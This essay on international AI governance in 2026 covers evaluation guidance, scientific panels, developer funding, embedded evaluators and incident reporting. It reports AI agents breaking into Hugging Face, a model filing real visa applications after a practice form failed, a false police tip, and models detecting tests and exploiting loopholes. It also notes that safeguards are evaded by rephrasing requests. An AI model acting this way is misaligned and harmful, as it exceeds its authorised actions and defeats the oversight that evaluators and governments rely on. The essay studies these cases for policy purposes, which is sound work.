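*Best Practice*, completed in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, turns these points into instructions for outside evaluators. Its most useful distinction is between producing answers and grading them. Evaluators should always grade every model in a comparison the same way, but they can use different prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may make another look weaker than it is. To measure the most a model can do, they should find the prompt that works best for it.

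An evaluator who keeps adjusting a prompt until the model does well on a set of questions may end up with a prompt that works only for those questions. The guidance therefore tells evaluators to split the questions. With 100 questions, they might use three for first experiments and 75 for tuning, then report the score on the remaining 22.

For the other causes of disagreement, it recommends running each question several times, stating how the attempts were combined, and comparing an automated grader with human judgement on a sample. Evaluators should record the model version, the hosting company and all settings, and keep full logs. They should also look for cheating, such as searching online for answers, and for signs that the model has recognised the test.

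Two institutes that follow the guidance could still publish different scores, but they could find out why. Knowing the reason is probably more useful to governments than a single official number, since the best score and the typical score measure different things. The guidance could also gain some legal weight. It notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations of the most capable models to be valid and reproducible, and the recommended records help show that they are.

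The guidance's main weakness is its scope. It covers automated tests, mostly of capability, and omits attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people do things they could not do before. These omitted methods provide the most evidence about severe risk. For instance, to learn whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen, researchers have to compare novices who use it with novices who do not. The guidance also leaves difficulties specific to agents to other publications, although the Network plans to address them next.

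The members left five questions open in February:

1. Should every evaluation start from a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm?
2. What should evaluators put first when money and time are short?
3. How much should they publish, given that details may help people misuse a model?
4. How flexible should report templates be?
5. How should they test whole AI systems, including tools and safeguards, instead of models alone?

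UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the answers that individual institutes had offered to three of these questions by July. France advised starting from the decision that a test will inform and doing quick tests before expensive ones. Canada argued for openness about aims and methods but secrecy about dangerous material, such as test questions on biological weapons. Singapore explained how to build realistic tests of whole systems. Nobody had settled the role of theories of harm or the form of the templates.

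### The International AI Safety Report

Joint tests produce new evidence about a few models, while the International AI Safety Report reviews existing research. Governments asked for the report at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the first edition came out in January 2025. The second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), followed in February 2026.

Yoshua Bengio chairs the project, and a team of more than 30 people writes most of the report, supported by a secretariat at the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Specialists review early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The companies that reviewed the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

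Reviewers can suggest changes, but the writers decide what to accept, and no government can veto a sentence. The report makes no policy recommendations. China nominated a member of the advisory panel. The United States is not on the published list of nominating countries, though many American researchers wrote or advised on the text.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act early, they may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. The report also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. This gap was becoming harder to close because models were more often distinguishing tests from real use and finding loopholes in the tests. The report concludes that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before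 release.

They found that safeguards had made it harder to get harmful answers from models, but people could still sometimes do so by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Developers can add several layers of protection, so that one catches what another misses. This works less well for open-weight models, because users can remove safeguards more easily and nobody can recall a model once it has been released. In 2025 several developers acted on incomplete evidence, adding safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

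### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It has 40 experts from all regions. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The panel first met in March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, in time for the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva.

The report covers much more than Bengio and colleagues' review, which narrowed its focus to risks at the frontier partly to avoid overlap. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven areas, including the economy, human rights, culture, child safety, and the science of AI and its security. The panel similarly concluded that governments that wait for clear proof may miss their chance to act. Bengio said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause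 catastrophic harm.

In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a shorter brief on the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Its announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), offers two explanations. The simpler one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one is that current training can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it concludes that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people could control more capable ones.

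The two bodies define "loss of control" somewhat differently. Bengio and colleagues use it to mean that AI operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, and they judged in February that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this. The UN panel's definition covers any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The July incident does not meet the first definition, because people did stop the agents, but it comes much closer to the second. Governments that quote the two documents could seem to disagree about the facts when they are only using the term differently.

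In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to another definition. He argues that the panel describes AI in neutral terms that leave out the people who design and train it, even though the panel itself reports that harm comes mainly from decisions about design and deployment. Because governments will use the panel's report as a reference, he expects this omission to reappear in their policies. The criticism applies less to the September brief, which discusses training methods and neglected security.

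### Comparison with the climate panel

Both bodies are modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. Government delegates approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley summit, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 | Two UN agencies, 1988 |
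| Authors | A chair and more than 30 writers | 40 experts | Hundreds of scientists for each assessment |
| Speed | About a year between editions | First report four months after first meeting | Roughly five to nine years between full assessments |
| Role of governments in the text | Their nominees comment | The experts agree the text themselves | Delegates approve the summary line by line |
| Main source of authority | Scientific expertise | Expertise and a mandate from the General Assembly | Expertise and governments' approval |

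The AI bodies have to be faster because their subject changes faster. The complexity of the tasks that AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to the UN report described in The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). Bengio and colleagues, using research published before December 2025, wrote that agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. At the UN report's rate, the length of those tasks would grow to between an hour and a half and four hours within a year. Even an annual report can therefore badly understate what models can do by the time the next one appears. Short briefs like the one in September, which came out about two months after the incident, are a sensible response.

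Line-by-line approval would make such speed almost impossible. It would also let any government that wants to protect a leading domestic company bargain over the wording. But governments find it harder to dismiss a text they have approved. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes this as a balance between political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and warns that institutions that lose that balance lose their authority.

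Government approval of a scientific report does not guarantee later support for it. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5 degrees of warming. Two months later, at a climate conference in Poland, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. The AI bodies are probably right to give up approval for speed, but this makes them more dependent on their members' reputations. Having Bengio at the head of both makes their work easier to coordinate, but it also makes any agreement between them weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups.

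### Does common evidence lead to common action?

The best argument that shared evidence helps coordination comes from the two-party game. When the lone racer gets 9 and mutual restraint is worth 8, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. If both sides accept evidence that the winner of a race might also lose control of its models, the value of racing alone might fall to 7. Restraint would then be the better choice for a side that is more than 80 per cent confident that the other will show restraint too, so promises that were useless before can work. However, both sides have to accept the evidence, and each has to know that the other does. Unlike secret national studies, a report with experts from rival countries can help with this.

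Protecting the ozone layer is the strongest historical case. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of the chemicals they suspected of damaging it. The scientific evidence against the chemicals became much stronger over the next few years, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase out the main ones. As with frontier AI, a few companies made most of the product. But those companies could sell substitutes, whereas a developer asked to hold back its best model has no such substitute to sell. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that did not join.

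However, people can share all their evidence and still fail to act. In Barrett and Dannenberg's chip game, every student had the same information, yet cooperation collapsed unless the range of possible thresholds was narrow. The reports on AI so far have not narrowed that range. They establish that nobody knows where the danger begins and that tests may not reveal it. These findings are a reason for caution, but if the game's result applies to AI, they will not make cooperation much easier.

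Climate policy is a similar case. The IPCC's first assessment in 1990 helped produce a UN treaty two years later, but global emissions have risen for most of the time since. Governments mostly accepted the science and argued about who should pay. With AI, the same evidence can even push governments in opposite directions. A test showing that a model is excellent at hacking gives governments a reason to restrict it, but also gives defence ministries a reason to want such a model before a rival has one.

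The record on AI is too short to show whether shared scientific reports influence what governments do. In September 2026, the month of the UN panel's brief, 21 countries and the European Commission backed the call for mandatory testing, which cited incidents similar to those in the brief. But the incidents were already public, so those governments might have acted without the brief. The United States and the UK helped launch the International AI Safety Report at Bletchley, but refused to sign the Paris statement a few weeks after the report's first edition appeared.

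Test results are more likely to lead to action if governments decide in advance how they will respond to them. They could agree, for example, that if a model solves a certain share of a hacking test, outside testers must check its safeguards before release. Such a rule is easier to accept before anyone knows whose model will reach the threshold first. The rule would also have to specify the prompts, tools, number of attempts and grader, or the developer and the testers could each produce a score that suited them.

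## What developers contribute: money, computing power and access

Running and improving tests of frontier models takes resources that developers have. Outside researchers need money and computing power, and government testers need access to the models. An evaluator who wants to know how a company handles a dangerous model before release also needs to see internal records and talk to staff. Developers have begun to provide all of these. They can usually end access whenever they like, but they have little control over money once they have given it away.

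### Money for outside research

The Alignment Project is an international fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. The UK AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with more than £15 million and announced another £12 million in February 2026, for a total of £27 million. The backers include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, charities such as Schmidt Sciences, a few investors, and the companies Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*.

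The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. A grant can reach £1 million, and occasionally more. In its summary of the first round, the UK AI Security Institute counts the whole £27 million as awarded, an average of about £450,000 per project. Less than ten months passed between the announcement and early December, which is too little time to judge the fund by its results.

The institute, not the companies, oversees the selection of projects, and OpenAI said its gift would only increase the number of vetted teams that could get money, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. Outside experts, most of them academics, advise on the fund's direction. One of them, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, so the fund is not completely separate from industry. But advisers on research priorities have much less influence than they would if they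 picked the recipients.

The AI Safety Fund belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In October that year, the four companies and several philanthropists announced more than $10 million for independent research, mainly on better ways to evaluate frontier models and find dangerous capabilities. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, administered the fund at first.

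These sums are tiny compared with what developers spend. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, or about $37 million a day. OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project was worth $7.5 million, or about five hours of this spending. The project's total funding from all backers is about $36 million at the same exchange rate, or roughly one day of OpenAI's spending. The AI Safety Fund's first $10 million equals about six and a half hours.

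The comparison leaves out the developers' own safety teams, which may cost far more than these gifts. But in-house work cannot replace outside research, because the company chooses the questions and can keep the answers secret. More money would probably have paid for more outside research. If OpenAI's gift let the fund support additional vetted teams, the fund had good projects it could not otherwise afford.

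The much larger sums that leaders announce at summits are mostly for purposes other than AI safety. Around the Paris summit in February 2025, Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France, largely for data centres, which is more than 3,000 times the size of the Alignment Project. A rough way to distinguish safety funding from other AI investment is to ask whether the spending would still make sense if AI posed no severe risks, as it would for a data centre but not for many alignment grants.

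Governments sometimes present safety funding together with the use of AI in public services. The British government announced the first alignment grants on 20 February 2026, the last day of the New Delhi summit. The announcement, as reposted by the grants website Granted AI, describes the research as a way to build confidence in AI "as it rewires public services and drives national renewal". The public may well accept safer systems more readily, but a total of what governments and companies spend on safety should include only the £27 million for alignment research, not spending on AI in public services.

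### Computing credits

The Alignment Project also offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits at its launch, the technology news site DIGIT reported. Researchers can spend such credits only on the donor's servers. At a hypothetical price of £2 an hour to rent one AI chip, £100,000 in credits would buy 50,000 chip-hours, enough to run 64 chips non-stop for about a month. A university team could use that to do serious experiments on a small model, but not to train anything close to the frontier.

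Donating computing credits costs a provider less than donating the same amount in cash, because the list price includes the provider's profit and some of the chips might otherwise have stood idle. The researchers also learn to use the provider's platform and may stay on as paying customers.

Developers also give evaluators free use of their models. METR has received access and tokens from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Free tokens usually only let a researcher send requests to a model that the company still controls, while a researcher with cloud credits can examine the internals of an open-weight model and retrain it.

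### Models for government testers

Government testers get early access to models mainly through voluntary agreements. In August 2024 the American institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give it access to major new models before and after release. The British institute also works with both companies.

OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that the British and American institutes were among the outside assessors of its o3 model. It also said it gave assessors early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, as well as the final candidates for launch. Early checkpoints give testers more time, but the finished model may be more capable or behave differently, so testers also need the final version.

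The tests concentrate on severe risks. The joint test described in UK AI Security Institute's *Pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic’s upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and how well the model's safeguards held up. Private laboratories test for some of the same risks. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, outside assessments of GPT-5 included hacking, planning laboratory work, deception and acting alone over long periods.

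The public announcements of the American agreements did not specify what a company may withhold. Because access is voluntary, the company can decide how many days the testers get, whether they see the model's private reasoning and whether they may use a version without safeguards. Each of these choices affects the result. For example, a team that has to get past the safeguards before measuring hacking skill may run out of time and report a score that understates the model's ability.

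Both the institutes and the companies can publish results. The institutes published a report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released the model. Companies also summarise outside findings in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it does this "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide what is relevant.

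The agreements give neither institute the power to stop a release, though some developers say they would accept such a power. In *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, Constantin (2026) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all published plans in mid-2026 that included independent testing before release, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency able to block a release.

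### Evaluators inside the companies

Even a perfect test just before release would come too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for months before selling it, during which the model could sabotage its successor or run without permission on the company's own computers. Safety also depends on the people and systems around the model, including whether the company monitors all internal use and how it responds to alarms. An outsider with access only to the finished model cannot check any of this.

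An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company and can see more of its internal systems. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei's September 2026 pledge that Anthropic would give such evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help to assess how it trained its models. Altman then promised much the same for OpenAI.

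Anthropic began working with Accenture, a consulting firm, on 18 September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that METR had begun work too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees received company equipment, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories set beforehand, and it decides what falls within them.

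Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed the limits of this access. It examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its broad conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had made redactions and list the kinds of important evidence it could not discuss.

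The hardest problem with embedded evaluation may be that outsiders need the same details a rival would most like to copy. They can't judge whether development is getting out of control without knowing how a company speeds up its research. Anthropic's reason for the redactions was reasonable, but readers still have to trust METR for much of the argument.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research and Transluce have described their terms in more detail.

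| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Ongoing access, begun by October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| What the evaluators can see | Internal tools, with access similar to Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and transcripts |
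| What the company can redact | Sensitive information in set categories; anything non-public in the November assessment | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluators can disclose about limits | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on the missing material | How redactions affected the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether limits affected the conclusions |

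OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. A delay is sensible when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use before the company fixes it. But it could also keep a bad result out of the news until after a product launch, so its length and the reason for it should be public.

OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any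 serious conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but sees the programme as a retreat from the September promise. Both judgements seem fair. OpenAI let the assessors in voluntarily, and they will see far more than they could from outside.

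### The conflict of interest

A developer can influence an outside evaluator because it supplies the model, may pay for the work, and can refuse to invite the evaluator back.

Payment is the easiest of these contributions to remove. METR accepts no compensation for its assessments, and Transluce takes no fee for its pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. By contrast, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the biggest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

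Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not depend on it financially. Accenture could probably meet that standard. If Anthropic paid the firm $1 billion over five years, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But that percentage measures only dependence on fees. Accenture has also built part of its own business on Claude, so a report that Claude was unsafe would embarrass both companies.

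METR, a small nonprofit, needs access from Anthropic but not its money. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR asked donors for about $5 million for each main area of work in 2026. Of the 15 model evaluations METR lists, 12 were partnerships with developers, all covering models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three had no company involvement and covered Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

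Fear of losing access can make an evaluator cautious. Suppose an evaluator hopes to do ten more assessments at a company and thinks a harsh report carries a 20 per cent risk that the company will shut it out. By publishing the report, it would lose two future assessments on average. It may sincerely decide that softening one paragraph is justified to avoid that loss.

In early 2026, METR assessed risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR's reliance on good relations with the companies shaped the process. A company could withdraw without METR announcing it, METR seldom fought over redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims.

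Gyges concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR is small, Anthropic could revoke any authority it has, and it acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and people at AI companies. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges's conclusion goes too far if it means that METR's work has no value. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk report, and outsiders would know less about the company without it. But Gyges is right that METR's authority depends on Anthropic. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank cannot ask its supervisor to leave.

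A possible acquisition can also create a conflict of interest. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined, according to a report in The Information cited by Mowshowitz. OpenAI's rules for its assessors include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts. Such rules can deal with shareholdings and job offers, but are less useful against friendship or the hope of a second contract.

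### What the safeguards leave open

The right to disclose redactions is the most useful safeguard so far. If a company removes the evidence for an alarming conclusion, readers at least learn that something is missing, though they cannot tell whether it would have convinced them. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators and companies are talking about verification too early. Until researchers agree on how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, she wants the evidence to be public so that others can challenge the judgement.

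OpenAI has agreed not to redact Apollo Research's findings merely because they are unfavourable, but it could still ask Apollo Research to remove unfavourable information that is also confidential. For example, if a secret training method taught a model to deceive its overseers, OpenAI could ask Apollo Research to remove a description of the method to protect the secret, even though the description would also reveal the danger.

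Apollo Research can publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip and mistakes, but it also gives management a say in what a worried employee can tell the public through an evaluator. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

The restriction on Transluce is stricter. It will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. The case for embedding was strongest for these models, since nobody outside the company can test them. Transluce will send its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee, which also hears disputes about access, is independent of OpenAI's executives and may act on a bad report, but these terms give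 no government a right to see the findings.

Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better than paying its evaluators directly, and it has set a target date of 15 December 2026 for a proposal on how governments could support evaluators. Under pooled funding, all developers would contribute money, and someone other than the company being evaluated would choose the evaluator.

Pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence that this can work. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment in which some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors. A central pool paid these auditors a fixed fee, and a second team rechecked some of their readings. They were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut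 their pollution. The economists also paid auditors for accuracy in the second year, so pooled payment does not explain the whole effect.

The Gujarat auditors had two advantages that AI evaluators lack. They measured known pollutants against a fixed limit, so a second team could check their readings, and the law required factories to accept audits. A pooled fund for AI would remove the developer's control over fees, but the developer could still refuse to give the evaluator access to its model. The EU's AI Office already has the power to seek access to a model, and a fund elsewhere would need a similar law.

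## Incident reports and joint emergency response

Developers and governments use tests, safeguards and evaluators to stop a dangerous model before it does harm. Some failures will get past them all, and the harm may happen far from the developer. Within hours, a criminal in one country can use a model running in another to break into computers in a third.

Mengesha argues that developers neglect this stage in their safety frameworks because they assume that prevention will work. But even if safeguards stop 99 per cent of serious attempts at misuse, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent.

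### Incidents, near misses and emergencies

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaks through limits people have set for it. A *near miss* is an event that could easily have become an incident, as when an agent tries to send a stolen password to a stranger and a firewall blocks the message. An *emergency* is an incident that is still unfolding, threatens severe harm and requires several organisations to act at once.

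Official definitions disagree about whether an incident has to cause harm. Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" must lead to a result such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). American federal guidance is broader. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. This applies even if nobody outside the company notices. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.)

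Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic test in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete applications, none of which the department processed. This looks like a control incident under the American definition, but it would be hard to fit into the EU's list of harms.

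Near misses are worth reporting because they provide lessons without causing damage. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that aviation rules require investigators to study near misses without assigning blame.

### Who has to tell whom

| Arrangement | Who tells whom | How soon | Do foreign governments learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of systemic-risk models tell the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Member states may; the Commission can tell others under confidentiality agreements but does not have to |
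| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers tell the state | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The law does not require it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers tell the state | 72 hours | The law does not require it |
| US federal guidance | Developers tell the government and affected parties | Voluntary | No settled arrangement |
| OECD common reporting format | Nobody has to report | No deadline | Only if governments choose to exchange reports |
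| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member companies tell one another | No public deadline | Only if someone passes the warning on |

Developers that follow the EU's Code must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025). The Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

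The same incident can be reportable in one place and not in another. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, while California officials said that the incident fell below their state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. In another case, independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May 2026. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws. The company filed no formal EU report on the case, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which adds that the EU's AI Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require one.

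Deadlines also help little if the developer is slow to notice an incident. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A 24-hour deadline that began at detection would not have prevented most of that delay.

The White House's AI task force announced in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, then appointed an official to design the reporting process. For now, companies largely decide how, when and what to report, as Fischer and Presta observe in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026).

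The OECD's common format for reporting AI incidents, published in 2025, has 29 criteria for describing an incident, including the harm and the AI system involved. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes it as an intended global benchmark, and the European Commission wants reporting under the EU AI Act to match it where possible. A shared format makes reports easier to compare, but someone still has to collect them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eight of the 20 jurisdictions did not require serious incidents to be reported, and that none required anyone to combine reports from different providers. If three companies' models failed in the same way, each company might report its own case without anyone noticing the pattern.

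Developers can see some of these patterns through the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025 its members, then all American companies, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Sharing helps because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards may defeat another's. But the agreement does not cover developers outside the Forum, and it gives governments no right to the shared information.

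On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot in which countries would agree on categories of incident and securely exchange reports, including reports of near misses (AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026)). He was speaking at a meeting of countries that had backed September's call for control of frontier models, which also asked for shared incident reports. Participation in the pilot would be voluntary, and the meeting's hosts, Finland and Norway, promised expert talks but set no timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026).

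### Lessons from health, nuclear power and infrastructure

The International Health Regulations give a government 48 hours to assess a worrying outbreak. If the outbreak may be an international emergency, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within another 24 hours. An outbreak meets this threshold if at least two of the following are true: its impact is serious, it is unusual, it could spread across borders, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. The WHO can also ask a government about an outbreak it has heard of from others.

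This approach would suit AI because officials can answer the questions before they know the cause. However, doctors and public laboratories usually detect outbreaks, while a private company may be the first to know that a model has been misused. Three days is also too long for an attack that spreads in hours. A legal deadline does not guarantee a quick answer either. The WHO asked China about the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 1 January 2020 and heard back on 3 January, although the regulations require a first reply within 24 hours.

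After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union announced the accident only after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation two days later. Within months, governments responded with the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires a country to immediately tell the International Atomic Energy Agency and the states that a dangerous release may reach. The duty to warn possible victims directly, before anyone has proved harm, would also work well for AI. Detection would be harder, because radiation sets off instruments abroad, while a hospital under attack may not know which model the attackers are using. GovAI therefore recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to their source.

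Nuclear regulators also rate events on a scale from 0 to 7. Mengesha values this shared vocabulary because countries do not have to argue about terms during a crisis. But the ratings can lag badly. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident at 4, then at 5, and raised the rating to 7 only after a month. An AI scale would need quick provisional ratings that officials could revise. China already has four severity levels for incidents involving generative AI, while the American guidance leaves severity scores to future work.

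The United States assigns each critical infrastructure sector a lead federal agency, which keeps in regular contact with the companies and public bodies that run it. The federal health department has this role for hospitals. These channels could already carry warnings about AI, since the people involved know one another. But they are national and organized by sector, and a single AI model could help attackers disrupt a hospital, a bank and a power grid on the same day. Three agencies might then each treat their part as a separate event.

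All three systems had years to learn from real emergencies. Mengesha doubts that AI governance can safely learn this way, because the harms may be more severe and leave less time to respond.

### The Scenario Response Registry

A public authority would run Mengesha's proposed registry of emergency plans, which would work in four steps:

1. **Scenarios.** An independent panel with rotating members writes a library of possible emergencies, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself.
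2. **Plans.** Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file "if-then" plans. Each states what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it has set aside. The plans are dated and follow a standard form.
3. **Review.** The registry compares the plans, points out gaps and overlaps, and suggests changes.
4. **Drills.** Participants rehearse the scenarios. The panel updates the library after drills and real incidents.

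The authority could reward good plans with access to public computing power or government contracts. Organisations might also post a bond, which they would lose if their trigger occurred and they failed to act.

The plans would help settle who is responsible for what. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 400 people, lists responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as an area for further work. However, a written plan is weak evidence of readiness. Mengesha warns that organisations may promise things they cannot do, or take a filed plan as proof that they are ready. Unannounced drills would be the best check, since they show whether anyone responds when called.

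### An attack on three hospitals

Suppose a developer in California discovers that people are using its released model to break into hospitals in Germany, Canada and Nigeria and lock patients' records. Because the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can close the attackers' accounts. But the attackers may already be inside the hospitals' systems, and can switch to another company's model.

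The developer would have to notify California within 24 hours if the attack legally counted as a critical safety incident and put lives at imminent risk. The Hugging Face case suggests it might not count as one. The White House would expect to hear immediately. The federal guidance would be of limited help, because its definition of a control incident excludes actions directed by an attacker. The developer would have two days to notify the EU's AI Office if the disruption in Germany was serious and irreversible, which is hard to judge on the first morning.

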